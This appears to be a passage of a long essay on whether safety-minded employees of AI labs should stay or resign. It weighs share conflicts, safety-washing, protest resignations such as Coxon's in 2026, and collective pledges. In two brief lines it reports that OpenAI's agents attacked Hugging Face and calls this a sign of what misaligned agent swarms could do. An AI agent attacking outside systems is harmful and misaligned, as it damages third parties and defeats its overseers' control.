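A lab employee whose colleagues think safety matters less than she does may come to agree with them without hearing any argument she would have accepted before she joined. 80,000 Hours reported in 2023 that some experts advised against lab jobs for this reason. It thought the labs' growing concern about risk made this less worrying, but still advised people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure to stay away. That advice is hard to apply to oneself because few people know how sensitive they are.

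The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered several of these pressures when he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, writing about the dangers of AI, and his new job was to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In an essay about the move, he worried that he would write less freely. Lab employees have to protect confidential information, they may hesitate to embarrass colleagues, and the public scrutinises what they say about AI more closely. They are also very busy. (Some labs have tried to restrict what people say after they leave as well.)

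Status adds to the pressure. An Anthropic employee who replied to Carlsmith listed a stable, high-status job among the likely biases in his thinking, along with his social circle, the fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. Thomson had felt much the same pleasure when he was a favourite dove. At a lab, the people who hear about a plan early and can comment on it privately are usually the ones whom leaders trust. An employee who wants to keep that access may therefore avoid public criticism that would make leaders trust her less, even when private criticism has failed.

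Thomson put even more weight on exhaustion. He thought tired officials lost their imagination and sense of proportion and had no time for new ideas. They also had a growing personal stake in being right, because changing course would mean admitting that a series of earlier decisions had been wrong. A researcher who has approved four models might face the same difficulty if she finds a flaw in the fifth that the others probably had too.

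### Should people who judge safety own shares?

One reader of Carlsmith's essay asked why he was comfortable taking shares in Anthropic. The reader thought that anyone who evaluates Claude's character should first make sure an unfavourable verdict won't cost them a fortune. Ideally, people with influence over risk assessments at any lab would also sell their other AI investments. But shares in their own employer create a more serious conflict, because they can affect that company's decisions.

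Carlsmith agreed that owning shares in the company would give him a real conflict of interest. The shares could bias his judgement, or simply give him a financial reason to prefer a choice that was bad for the world. The danger is greatest in decisions such as whether to drop out of the race to build advanced AI, and for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. But Carlsmith also wanted the money, partly to give away and partly for his family, his security and the freedom to fund his own projects. He pointed out that an employee paid entirely in cash may still avoid annoying people who could fire her. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and to reconsider as he learned more about his role.

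He was unsure what rule labs should adopt. They could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash and match other researchers' total pay. If labs do neither, safety staff who feel obliged to refuse their shares take a large pay cut. Some strong researchers who care about both safety and money would then work on making models more capable instead.

The Anthropic employee who had listed his biases also held shares, but he thought their value affected him very little. When he argued for steps that would cost the company money, he didn't notice his own finances influencing him. Another participant answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe him, but remained confident that social pressures affected him far more than the shares did. Someone else replied that the social pressures called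 for precautions too, and didn't justify accepting the shares.

The participants also considered how shares affect an employee's credibility. In an internal argument, a shareholder who favours an expensive delay can tell her colleagues that she will lose money along with them. The public has more trouble telling what is in a lab's interest, and many people already suspect that labs talk about extinction to attract business. Someone warning the public is therefore probably more convincing without shares.

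Pledging shares to charity changes who would lose money from a decision, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Suppose an employee with $4 million in shares is deciding whether to recommend a delay that would lower the company's value by 3 percent, which would cost her $120,000. If she had pledged half her shares, she and the charities would each lose $60,000. According to the Anthropic employee who described the scheme, the company adds three dollars to every dollar that relatively early employees give, on up to half their shares. If it paid that match in shares, the charities' stake would be $8 million, and the delay would cost them $240,000. A generous employee might find that harder to accept than losing $120,000 herself.

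### What research on doctors suggests

Doctors have faced the same question for decades, because drug and device companies pay many of them. *A Discussion of Conflicts of Interest in Plastic Surgery and Possible Remedies* cites a 2016 study that found that doctors who had received even one meal from a company prescribed more of the drug it was promoting. This is an association, and companies may prefer to buy meals for doctors who already like their products. Still, a meal is worth far less than a grant of shares in a leading lab.

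Most doctors think that industry influences other doctors more than themselves, according to *Conflict of Interest*, a study of Iranian breast cancer specialists. At least a third of the specialists would have accepted a trip from a company promoting a drug, yet most said that promotion had no effect on what they prescribed. People with financial ties also tend to worry less about such ties. In *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 67 percent of reviewers without ties to industry thought that any fee from a drug company, however small, would probably bias an author, compared with 33 percent of those with ties. The payments may have made reviewers complacent, or reviewers who were already relaxed about such payments may have been more willing to accept them.

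Confidence in one's own integrity may make the problem worse. Sah (2024), in *Deep Professionalism*, describes a study of 400 managers. Those with an inflated sense of their own professionalism were more willing to accept conflicts of interest because they believed they could resist any influence. Sah adds that they can neither predict their bias nor recognise it afterwards. Reminding doctors to put patients first reduces bias, but removing the conflict of interest reduces it more. Her article is a short opinion piece that relies partly on her own research, but its account of self-knowledge fits the survey of Iranian specialists.

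Nobody has run a comparable study at an AI lab, and safety researchers differ from doctors in ways that might matter. Many joined because they feared the technology, and a disaster would harm them too. They also get even less feedback. A doctor sees some of her patients recover, while a researcher who approves a slightly too risky model will usually see nothing happen. The medical evidence therefore undermines the claim that an employee would notice if her shares were influencing her. It also supports giving the people who judge safety cash instead of shares of the same value, which would spare them the pay cut that worried Carlsmith.

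### Lending the lab a good name

Even if staying doesn't affect an employee's judgement, it may still do harm by making the lab look safer than it is. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, argues this in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*. He says that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell their products. Critics call this safety-washing.

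Thomson saw the White House use doubters in a similar way, because they seemed best able to reassure intellectuals who opposed the war. A senior colleague who also had misgivings spent three quarters of his working days on public relations, answering important critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen and academics. Thomson received members of Women's Strike for Peace, with orders to keep them away from busy policy-makers. He also had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*. He asked for a question mark after the title, but his superiors refused.

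A lab can benefit from a respected employee without giving her any such duties. Applicants may take her presence as evidence that the lab is responsible, and critics who know her may soften their criticism. Organisations that recommend lab jobs may also improve the labs' reputations. In the discussion of Ellen's argument, one reader raised this "halo effect" with 80,000 Hours. Ellen had complained that its job board described posts at labs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems, even when the work was product engineering or IT support. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings he had questioned, but maintained that a lab job, even outside safety, can be the best next step for some of its readers.

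Another participant raised the replacement effect in reply to Ellen. If safety-minded people refused these jobs, he wrote, others would take them and the safety-washing would continue, only slightly less effectively. That may be true of a junior researcher unknown outside the lab. It is less convincing for a famous one, because her replacement would not bring the same reputation to the lab.

In the invented example of an employee deciding whether to leave, staying scored 5.05 and leaving 4. Suppose her good name does another 1.5 units of harm by weakening outside criticism, and a successor's would do 0.3. With a 70 percent chance that the lab appoints a successor, the extra harm from staying is 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 1.29. Staying then scores 3.76, so she should leave. Nobody has measured this kind of harm, so a real employee could only guess at it. She might start by looking at how often the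 lab mentions her in recruitment, advertising or evidence to legislators.

### Can open dissent correct the impression?

Staff can reduce this harm by saying publicly what they think of their employer. Carlsmith did so in his essay before he started work, and it makes clear that he doesn't fully endorse the company. He wrote that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He thought that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also said that he felt better about working at Anthropic than at some of its competitors. He thought the company probably did more good than harm, but he didn't consider that question decisive.

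Far more people will learn that Carlsmith works at Anthropic than will read a long essay about his reservations. He also said he wouldn't feel obliged to speak out whenever the company did something he disagreed with. That is a reasonable limit for someone with a demanding job, but it means his silence about a decision doesn't show that he agrees with it, though some outsiders will assume it does.

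Open dissent can improve a lab's reputation, because a company whose employees say alarming things in public looks tolerant and honest. Johnson's advisers could similarly feel fair-minded after listening to Ball. One reader of Carlsmith's essay remarked that many Anthropic employees seemed to share his views, yet these didn't appear to guide the company's lobbying. If so, legislators hear a milder message from the company than the public hears from its staff. Dissent best corrects this favorable impression when it concerns a specific decision, such as the company's position on a bill, because outsiders can then see whether the decision changes.

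### Safeguards, and who can check them

Carlsmith settled the terms for his public writing before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve anything specifically about his work there. On other subjects, including AI, he can publish what he likes as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He does keep the company's communications staff informally updated about planned writing on AI. He said he would regard losing this freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. The informal updates are a weak point in the arrangement, since a colleague can discourage an article without forbidding it.

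The essay also protects him against a gradual change of mind, because it records what he believed when he arrived. If he writes in a few years that the danger is small, readers can ask which argument or discovery persuaded him. He refused to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' views, since they might be right. He planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently, which gives him some chance of noticing if his colleagues are changing his mind without good reasons.

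Carlsmith intended to avoid commitments that depended on his job or the value of his shares, so that he could afford to leave. 80,000 Hours recommends savings that would cover at least 6 to 12 months. Such savings remove the fear of not paying the rent, but do little to make up for losing millions in unvested shares. They also don't make anyone outspoken. Hirschman observed in a later essay, quoted by The Intercept, that people use their voice with special energy when they have "nowhere to exit to". An employee with plenty of savings and several job offers might leave without arguing.

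Writing down conditions for resigning in advance would be the most direct way to counter the habit of waiting for a more important occasion. Carlsmith made only a general commitment, except about his freedom to write. He hoped that if he came to see the job as a mistake, he would admit it and leave. Precise conditions are hard to write, because the right response depends on circumstances. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said something similar about when a company should stop developing AI. No single level of capability would settle the matter for him. He would want to know how good the safeguards were, whether the AI showed signs of malice, and whether a pause would persuade anyone else to stop.

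An employee can still set conditions for resigning that need little interpretation. She might decide to resign if the lab releases a model over the written objection of its head of safety, or if she can't name one important decision that she has changed in 18 months. If she later finds reasons to ignore a condition, she should have to explain them to somebody who isn't paid by the lab. That person can help only if she is candid, and confidentiality may prevent her from telling him what he most needs to know.

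The table shows how far other people could verify each safeguard.

| Safeguard | What others can check | What rests on the employee's word |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed terms for public writing | The terms, if the lab confirms them, and whether she keeps publishing | What she decided not to write |
| Published disagreement | Whether her later statements differ from her earlier ones | Why she changed her mind |
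| Finances that make leaving easy | A binding pledge, or proof that she has given up her shares | Her savings, and whether she feels free to go |
| Conditions for resigning | Whether she left, if the conditions and the event are both public | Everything, if she keeps the conditions private |
| Outside advisers | Whether a named adviser confirms that she consulted him | How much she told him, and whether she listened |

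By this standard, Carlsmith's strongest safeguard is his published disagreement, and the hardest to verify is his financial independence. Giving up his shares would have been easier to verify than his finances or his reasons for staying, but he postponed doing so.

Thomson ended his article with a more drastic remedy, which he attributed to Henry Stimson, a former secretary of war. Asked how to bring peace to the world, Stimson reportedly recommended bringing a few able men who believed in peace to Washington, working them until they stopped believing in it, and then replacing them with others who still did. A safety-minded employee could apply this by setting a date, perhaps two years ahead, to leave unless an outside adviser agrees she should stay. If she left, the lab would lose her experience, but she would have had time to train a successor who isn't yet tired.

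## What a public departure achieves outside the lab

An employee who leaves loses her influence inside the lab but may gain some outside it. In the formula for staying or leaving, g is the effect of leaving publicly. Its size depends on whether outsiders believe her and whether anyone with power over the labs then acts.

### Why quitting can be more convincing than speaking

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether an employee who calls her company's product dangerous is sincere or is advertising how powerful it is. A resignation helps them tell, because someone who doesn't believe the warning has little reason to give up a well-paid job and unvested shares to make it. Economists call such an action a costly signal.

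A resignation in protest can be stronger evidence of sincere concern than a public warning from an employee who stays. Suppose an outsider sees a 20 percent chance that a given employee sincerely thinks her lab is reckless (all numbers here are invented). Suppose 60 percent of sincere critics would say so in public while keeping their jobs, and 30 percent of the other employees would do the same, perhaps because they enjoy the attention. Hearing such a warning raises the outsider's estimate from 20 percent to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24), or 33 percent. If 10 percent of sincere critics would resign in protest but only 1 percent of the others would, a resignation raises the estimate from 20 percent to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.008), or 71 percent. The outsider learns very little from an employee's decision to stay, since 90 percent of sincere critics stay too.

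Leaving publicly shows that an employee means what she says, but she could still be wrong. It also ends the conflict of interest created by her salary and shares, provided she keeps none of the shares. She no longer needs her employer's approval to publish her opinions, unless she has signed an agreement giving up that freedom.

### What OpenAI asked of people who left

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. If they refused, they could lose shares that had already vested. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox. Under such an agreement, outsiders can't tell whether a silent former employee is content or has promised to keep quiet.

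Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign, which according to the *New York Times* put at risk shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. After Piper's article, Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the terms, but a few days later Vox published company documents that carried his signature and gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' shares. OpenAI released former staff from the promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

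No other departure from a lab has had such a clear result. Kokotajlo's refusal helped expose a specific practice that journalists could document and OpenAI could easily drop. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former lab employees signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking the labs to allow criticism and protect people who report risks. In 2025 California gave some lab employees legal protection for reporting risks, though how much the letter contributed is unclear.

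Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team until May 2024. When he left, he wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced a board safety committee that included Altman, but nobody outside the company knows whether Leike's posts prompted it. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, which let him continue his research but meant he now worked for an OpenAI competitor.

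Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, a year after he left OpenAI. *AI 2027* describes a race to superintelligence month by month, and Vice-President JD Vance said he had read it. The scenario relied mainly on public trends, so it didn't matter much that Kokotajlo's inside knowledge was getting old.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

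Coxon was 27 and almost unknown when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In a thread on X, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. In his view, people at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first. That reasoning applies the replacement argument for staying to a whole company.

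Coxon wanted the American labs to agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stressed that Coxon hadn't called the labs' safety work fake. He had objected that it couldn't withstand the pressure on the companies, and that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone.

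The resignation cost him money because none of an Anthropic employee's shares vest in the first six months, and he left after four, as he told Axios in an interview that Free Press Journal summarised. He kept his OpenAI shares. His criticism of OpenAI is more convincing because it could have lowered their value, but his criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, could have raised it. In November he called the OpenAI shares "blood money" while admitting that he liked money. After people mocked him for this, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). The promise would have been a stronger signal in September, before the mockery.

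Coxon also told Axios that he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he was worried about what competition would lead to. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label of whistleblower because he thinks he only said in public what researchers say in private. His resignation was therefore evidence of what people at the labs believe, but only weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves.

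In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Goertzel (2026) objected that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined a lab, and that a network of activists had helped him choose the timing. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people did spread his message quickly. Planning doesn't reduce what he gave up, so it doesn't make him less sincere. But if Goertzel is right about Coxon's earlier views, Coxon may have left without seeing anything at work that changed his mind, so outsiders should learn less about the labs from his departure.

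### Why this resignation spread

The thread reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026). The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put it at 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation. That implies about 6 million for Leike, who had led a safety team and knew far more about the subject. (Views count how often X displayed a post, so they say nothing about how many readers it persuaded.)

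Events probably explain more of this difference than anything about the two men. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September 2026 the public was more receptive, because OpenAI's models had made a striking advance in mathematics and its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

An employee thinking about resigning can't count on such good timing. Suppose one public resignation in 20 attracts wide attention and reduces harm by 40 units, while each of the others reduces it by half a unit. The average is about 2.5 units, although the typical result is 0.5. In the invented example from earlier, staying scored 5.05. If the employee's next job is worth 3 units, leaving scores about 5.5 on average and she should go. If only one resignation in 40 attracts wide attention, leaving scores about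 4.5 and she should stay. She has very few past cases to help her judge which rate is more accurate.

Coxon's decision was easier by this measure. After four months he can't have had much influence over Anthropic's safety decisions, and his work on pretraining directly made models more capable. His leaving therefore removed little protection, so even a small g would have made it the better choice.

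### What followed within a week

Staff at several labs pressured their executives. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, drew on interviews with a dozen employees, six of whom said some staff were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind then voiced their fears under their own names. Altman told employees at a meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

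Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon's thread on 9 September. The Associated Press reported that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. According to The National, he had already proposed legislation against superintelligent models. If so, the thread gave him an occasion to promote a plan he already had.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

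- Each leading lab gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

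Altman endorsed slowing down the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms.

### How much of it did Coxon cause?

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of view: AI was speeding up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He did not list Coxon's resignation as a reason, though he said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The plan would also have been hard to prepare in four days, since it involved giving outsiders desks, badges and laptops. Altman's reply suggests that the resignation did not start the discussion at OpenAI either. He said pacing had been a primary topic there "in recent weeks", as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported.

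Other insiders had raised the subject before Coxon did. In July, more than a thousand lab employees had called for ways to slow AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the day before Coxon resigned that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote a few hours before Coxon's thread that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to look responsible but also to avoid any slowdown that would reduce their revenue.

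The labs would probably have announced something similar that autumn without Coxon. He more likely affected the timing and the size of the audience. The best evidence of his influence is that several other employees spoke out in direct reply to him. Connor Leahy, who runs the American branch of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. If Coxon's thread reduced that fear, it may have increased the influence of people who stayed at the labs.

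### What had changed by December

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. By then the company had taken or announced several measures:

- Outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. OpenAI had announced its own assessors that month, with narrower access.
- Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment.
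- After training any model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this rule as an experiment.
- Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

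Outsiders can't easily check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary on techtrenches.dev, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date. The commentator found an earlier mention of the delay in Anthropic's 26 October prospectus and, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risks, accepted that the company had postponed something. He also noted that it had released new products in September and November. Anthropic's share price rose by almost 16 percent on the day of the essay, though he suspected that index fund purchases explained part of the rise.

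Even a genuine six-week delay is small compared with the acceleration that worried Amodei. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, a year's worth of the earlier progress takes six months. Stopping all work for six weeks would stretch this to seven and a half months, but Anthropic continued running smaller experiments.

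The labs had hardly moved on Coxon's main demand. Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", and had only proposed federal legislation to set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of that proposal but thought that even Anthropic's standards were far too low. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for flexible limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human ability. Coxon spent the day of Anthropic's stock market debut with protesters outside its headquarters. He told AFP that only political action would slow the companies down.

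### How a former insider loses her audience

Even at the height of public interest, few people who leave get much attention. Joe Benton, who had worked on an Anthropic safety team, explained his departure three days after Coxon's thread. He wrote that safety researchers felt trapped. If they stopped, "other, less conscientious people" would take their place, and if they continued, they might take part in enormous harm. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down for* (2026) mentioned him, but the article was about Amodei. The press was already focused on Coxon, although Benton had described the dilemma more precisely.

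Coxon's audience shrank as well. In November he said that a chart Anthropic had shown to investors reflected a major reason for his resignation. The chart shows the efficiency of the company's pretraining methods rising, but it has no figures on its vertical axis. His post drew more than a million views, roughly a hundredth as many as his resignation had. Omar Khattab of MIT thought the chart had no content, because a footnote described the points as approximate and purely illustrative. The absolute figures might have settled the argument. Coxon said he wished he could discuss them but wouldn't break his confidentiality agreement, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026).

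This problem gets worse over time because someone who leaves a lab can no longer read its internal risk reports, hear what worries her former colleagues, or inspect its next model. If development doubles in speed, her knowledge may go out of date twice as fast. She can slow her loss of influence by doing work that doesn't depend on inside information, as Kokotajlo did with forecasting.

### Joseph Rotblat and the officials who resigned

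The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, at the end of 1944. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build one first, and he asked to go home to Britain when he learned that the Germans had abandoned their effort. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that security officers suspected him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He rebutted the accusation but had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The project continued, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

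Rotblat's departure was secret and couldn't persuade anybody, so his influence came from what he did later. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to reduce the nuclear danger. The meetings contributed to later arms control treaties, and he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But he could have done this kind of work without leaving early, as Eugene Rabinowitch, another founder of Pugwash, had worked on the bomb project until the end of the war. Staying didn't give scientists much control over the bomb either. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition against using it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but they failed to prevent the bombing.

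In the formula's terms, Rotblat had a g close to zero and a large w, the good he did in his later work, but that work took more than a decade to begin. Coxon expects highly dangerous AI systems by the end of 2027, so he thinks there is too little time for the safety research he would ideally do. Only someone who expects slower progress than Coxon does can justify leaving by pointing to Rotblat's career.

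The count of 34 cases in 70 years suggests that senior American officials seldom resign in public protest, which leaves little evidence for estimating g. *Resignation in Protest*, by Weisband and Franck, contrasts this with Britain, where a minister who resigns usually keeps a seat in Parliament, can explain the decision to the House and has a fair chance of returning to office. An American official who resigns also loses her public platform.

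AI researchers are closer to the British ministers, since they can publish what they think and often find good work quickly. This should make public resignations more common, but it also makes each one a weaker signal. Suppose leaving becomes so easy that 20 percent of sincere critics in the first example resign in protest, along with 5 percent of everyone else. A resignation then raises the outsider's estimate from 20 to 50 percent, rather than to 71 percent.

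### Do warnings from people who stay carry as much weight?

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed much of what Coxon had said while keeping their jobs at Anthropic. They gave up no shares, and both had a personal interest in the company's success. Yet they led safety teams and admitted serious problems shortly before the company's planned sale of shares to the public. This risked annoying the people who decide their careers, which made their support more credible, though less so than if they had given up shares.

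They could also say things that Coxon couldn't say with the same authority. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The head of alignment research is describing his own field when he says that his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about AI systems that improve themselves. Both men can update these judgements as new models come out.

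Their statements aren't a clean test, because they were replying to a resignation that was already attracting attention. Pachocki and Clark are a better comparison. They held more senior posts than Coxon and expressed related worries within about a day of his thread, without resigning. Neither drew a similar reaction, though their language was also much milder. But Nolan noted that several researchers had already left labs with dramatic warnings, and this case differed because senior staff who stayed had confirmed parts of what Coxon said. Coxon's departure attracted the attention, and Hubinger and Marks made it harder for sceptics to dismiss him as a disgruntled newcomer.

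People who stay face the question of why they are still there. Hubinger answered that Anthropic is trying its best. Some listeners will conclude that he can't be as worried as he claims, although his position is consistent if he believes his research reduces the danger. For someone with his influence, speaking out from inside may achieve much of what resigning would while keeping a safety-minded person in the post. A researcher four months into the job lacks his authority, has little influence to lose, and may have to resign before anyone outside will listen.

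## When many people face the same choice

An employee who asks what her resignation would change usually treats her colleagues' choices as fixed. If every safety-minded researcher does this, they may all stay because one departure would achieve little, even though they could have slowed the lab by leaving together.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab has 100 safety-minded researchers who would be hard to replace. Each one who leaves takes away 0.2 units of protection. If at least 60 leave, the lab can't keep up its pace, and the slowdown is worth 100 units. If 59 leave, the result is a loss of 11.8 units, but if 60 leave, it is a net gain of 100 − 12 = 88.

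An employee at this lab should stay if nobody else is leaving, but leave if 59 others are. If she doesn't know what the others will do, she should leave if there is more than a 0.2 percent chance that her departure will be decisive, because 0.002 × 100 = 0.2. (This ignores her pay and the good she could do elsewhere.) Game theorists call this situation an assurance problem. Everyone wants the same outcome, but each person needs to know that enough others will act.

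The table shows what would probably happen at real labs, where "most" means most of the safety-minded staff.

| Who leaves | Caution inside the labs | Speed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Unchanged | Unchanged | The race continues, with whatever influence safety-minded staff have |
| A few | Falls at the labs they leave | Hardly changes | Those labs become somewhat more dangerous |
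| Most, at one lab | Collapses there, but may rise at labs that hire the leavers | That lab slows if it can't replace them, but its rivals don't | A rival may take the lead, which helps only if it is more careful |
| Most, at every lab | Collapses everywhere | The industry slows for as long as replacements are scarce | Governments gain time, but the people still building AI are the least worried |

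Even the last outcome is good only if somebody uses the extra time, and it happens only if many people leave or those who leave are very hard to replace. If safety-minded people are a tenth of the researchers and do the same work as everyone else, the industry would slow by less than a tenth even if nearly all of them left.

### Pledging to leave if enough others do

A conditional commitment is a promise to act only if enough other people promise the same. In the invented example, researchers could pledge to resign once 60 of them have signed. If only 40 sign, nobody has to resign, and the lab stays as cautious as it was.

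In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter used an imaginary crowd to show how a small change in one person's willingness to act can change what a whole group does. Adapted to a lab, his example has 100 employees who will each leave only after a certain number of others have left. The first needs no departures, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first departure triggers the second, and eventually everyone leaves. If the second employee needs two departures instead of one, the first employee leaves, nobody follows, and an outsider would conclude that hardly anyone was worried.

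A pledge could succeed where the chain of departures failed. Sixty of these employees would leave if they knew that 59 others were leaving too, so a pledge with a quota of 60 would get enough signatures. It would also give the lab a chance to meet their demands before anyone left.

Making people believe the promises is difficult. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023, but the board gave way before anyone had to prove they meant it. Some people will sign because their friends have, and others will hold back, hoping the quota fills without them. Employers may also punish the organisers of a pledge that has only half the signatures it needs. A lawyer or another trusted outsider could keep the names secret until enough people had signed, but nobody else could check the list until then.

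### What *Pacing the Frontier* asks for

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, is the largest joint statement by lab employees so far. Its signers warn that AI may soon automate much of AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They point out that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

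*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list with 1,134 signers on the first day. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later reported 1,324. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes figures showing that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of the first day. These percentages use LinkedIn's staff counts, which include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher.

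The letter's signers ask a government to prepare for a slowdown, but promise nothing about their own conduct, such as quitting or striking. The letter is also hardly a threat to their employers, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

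The request was mild enough for people with quite different opinions to support. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow down together to survive. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, complained that the letter played down the danger. thezvi replied that the letter had to be this vague to get so many important people to sign.

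Even so, a conditional pledge would be easier to organise after the letter than before it. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows the others are worried and knows that the others know this too. In an online discussion in 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind had said he would be shocked if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked the world to shut down every lab, including their own. The letter attracted more than 20 times that number, though for a far weaker request. But nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signers (267) withheld their names despite support for the letter from two of the main employers, and a pledge to resign would presumably frighten people more.

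### Organising without resigning

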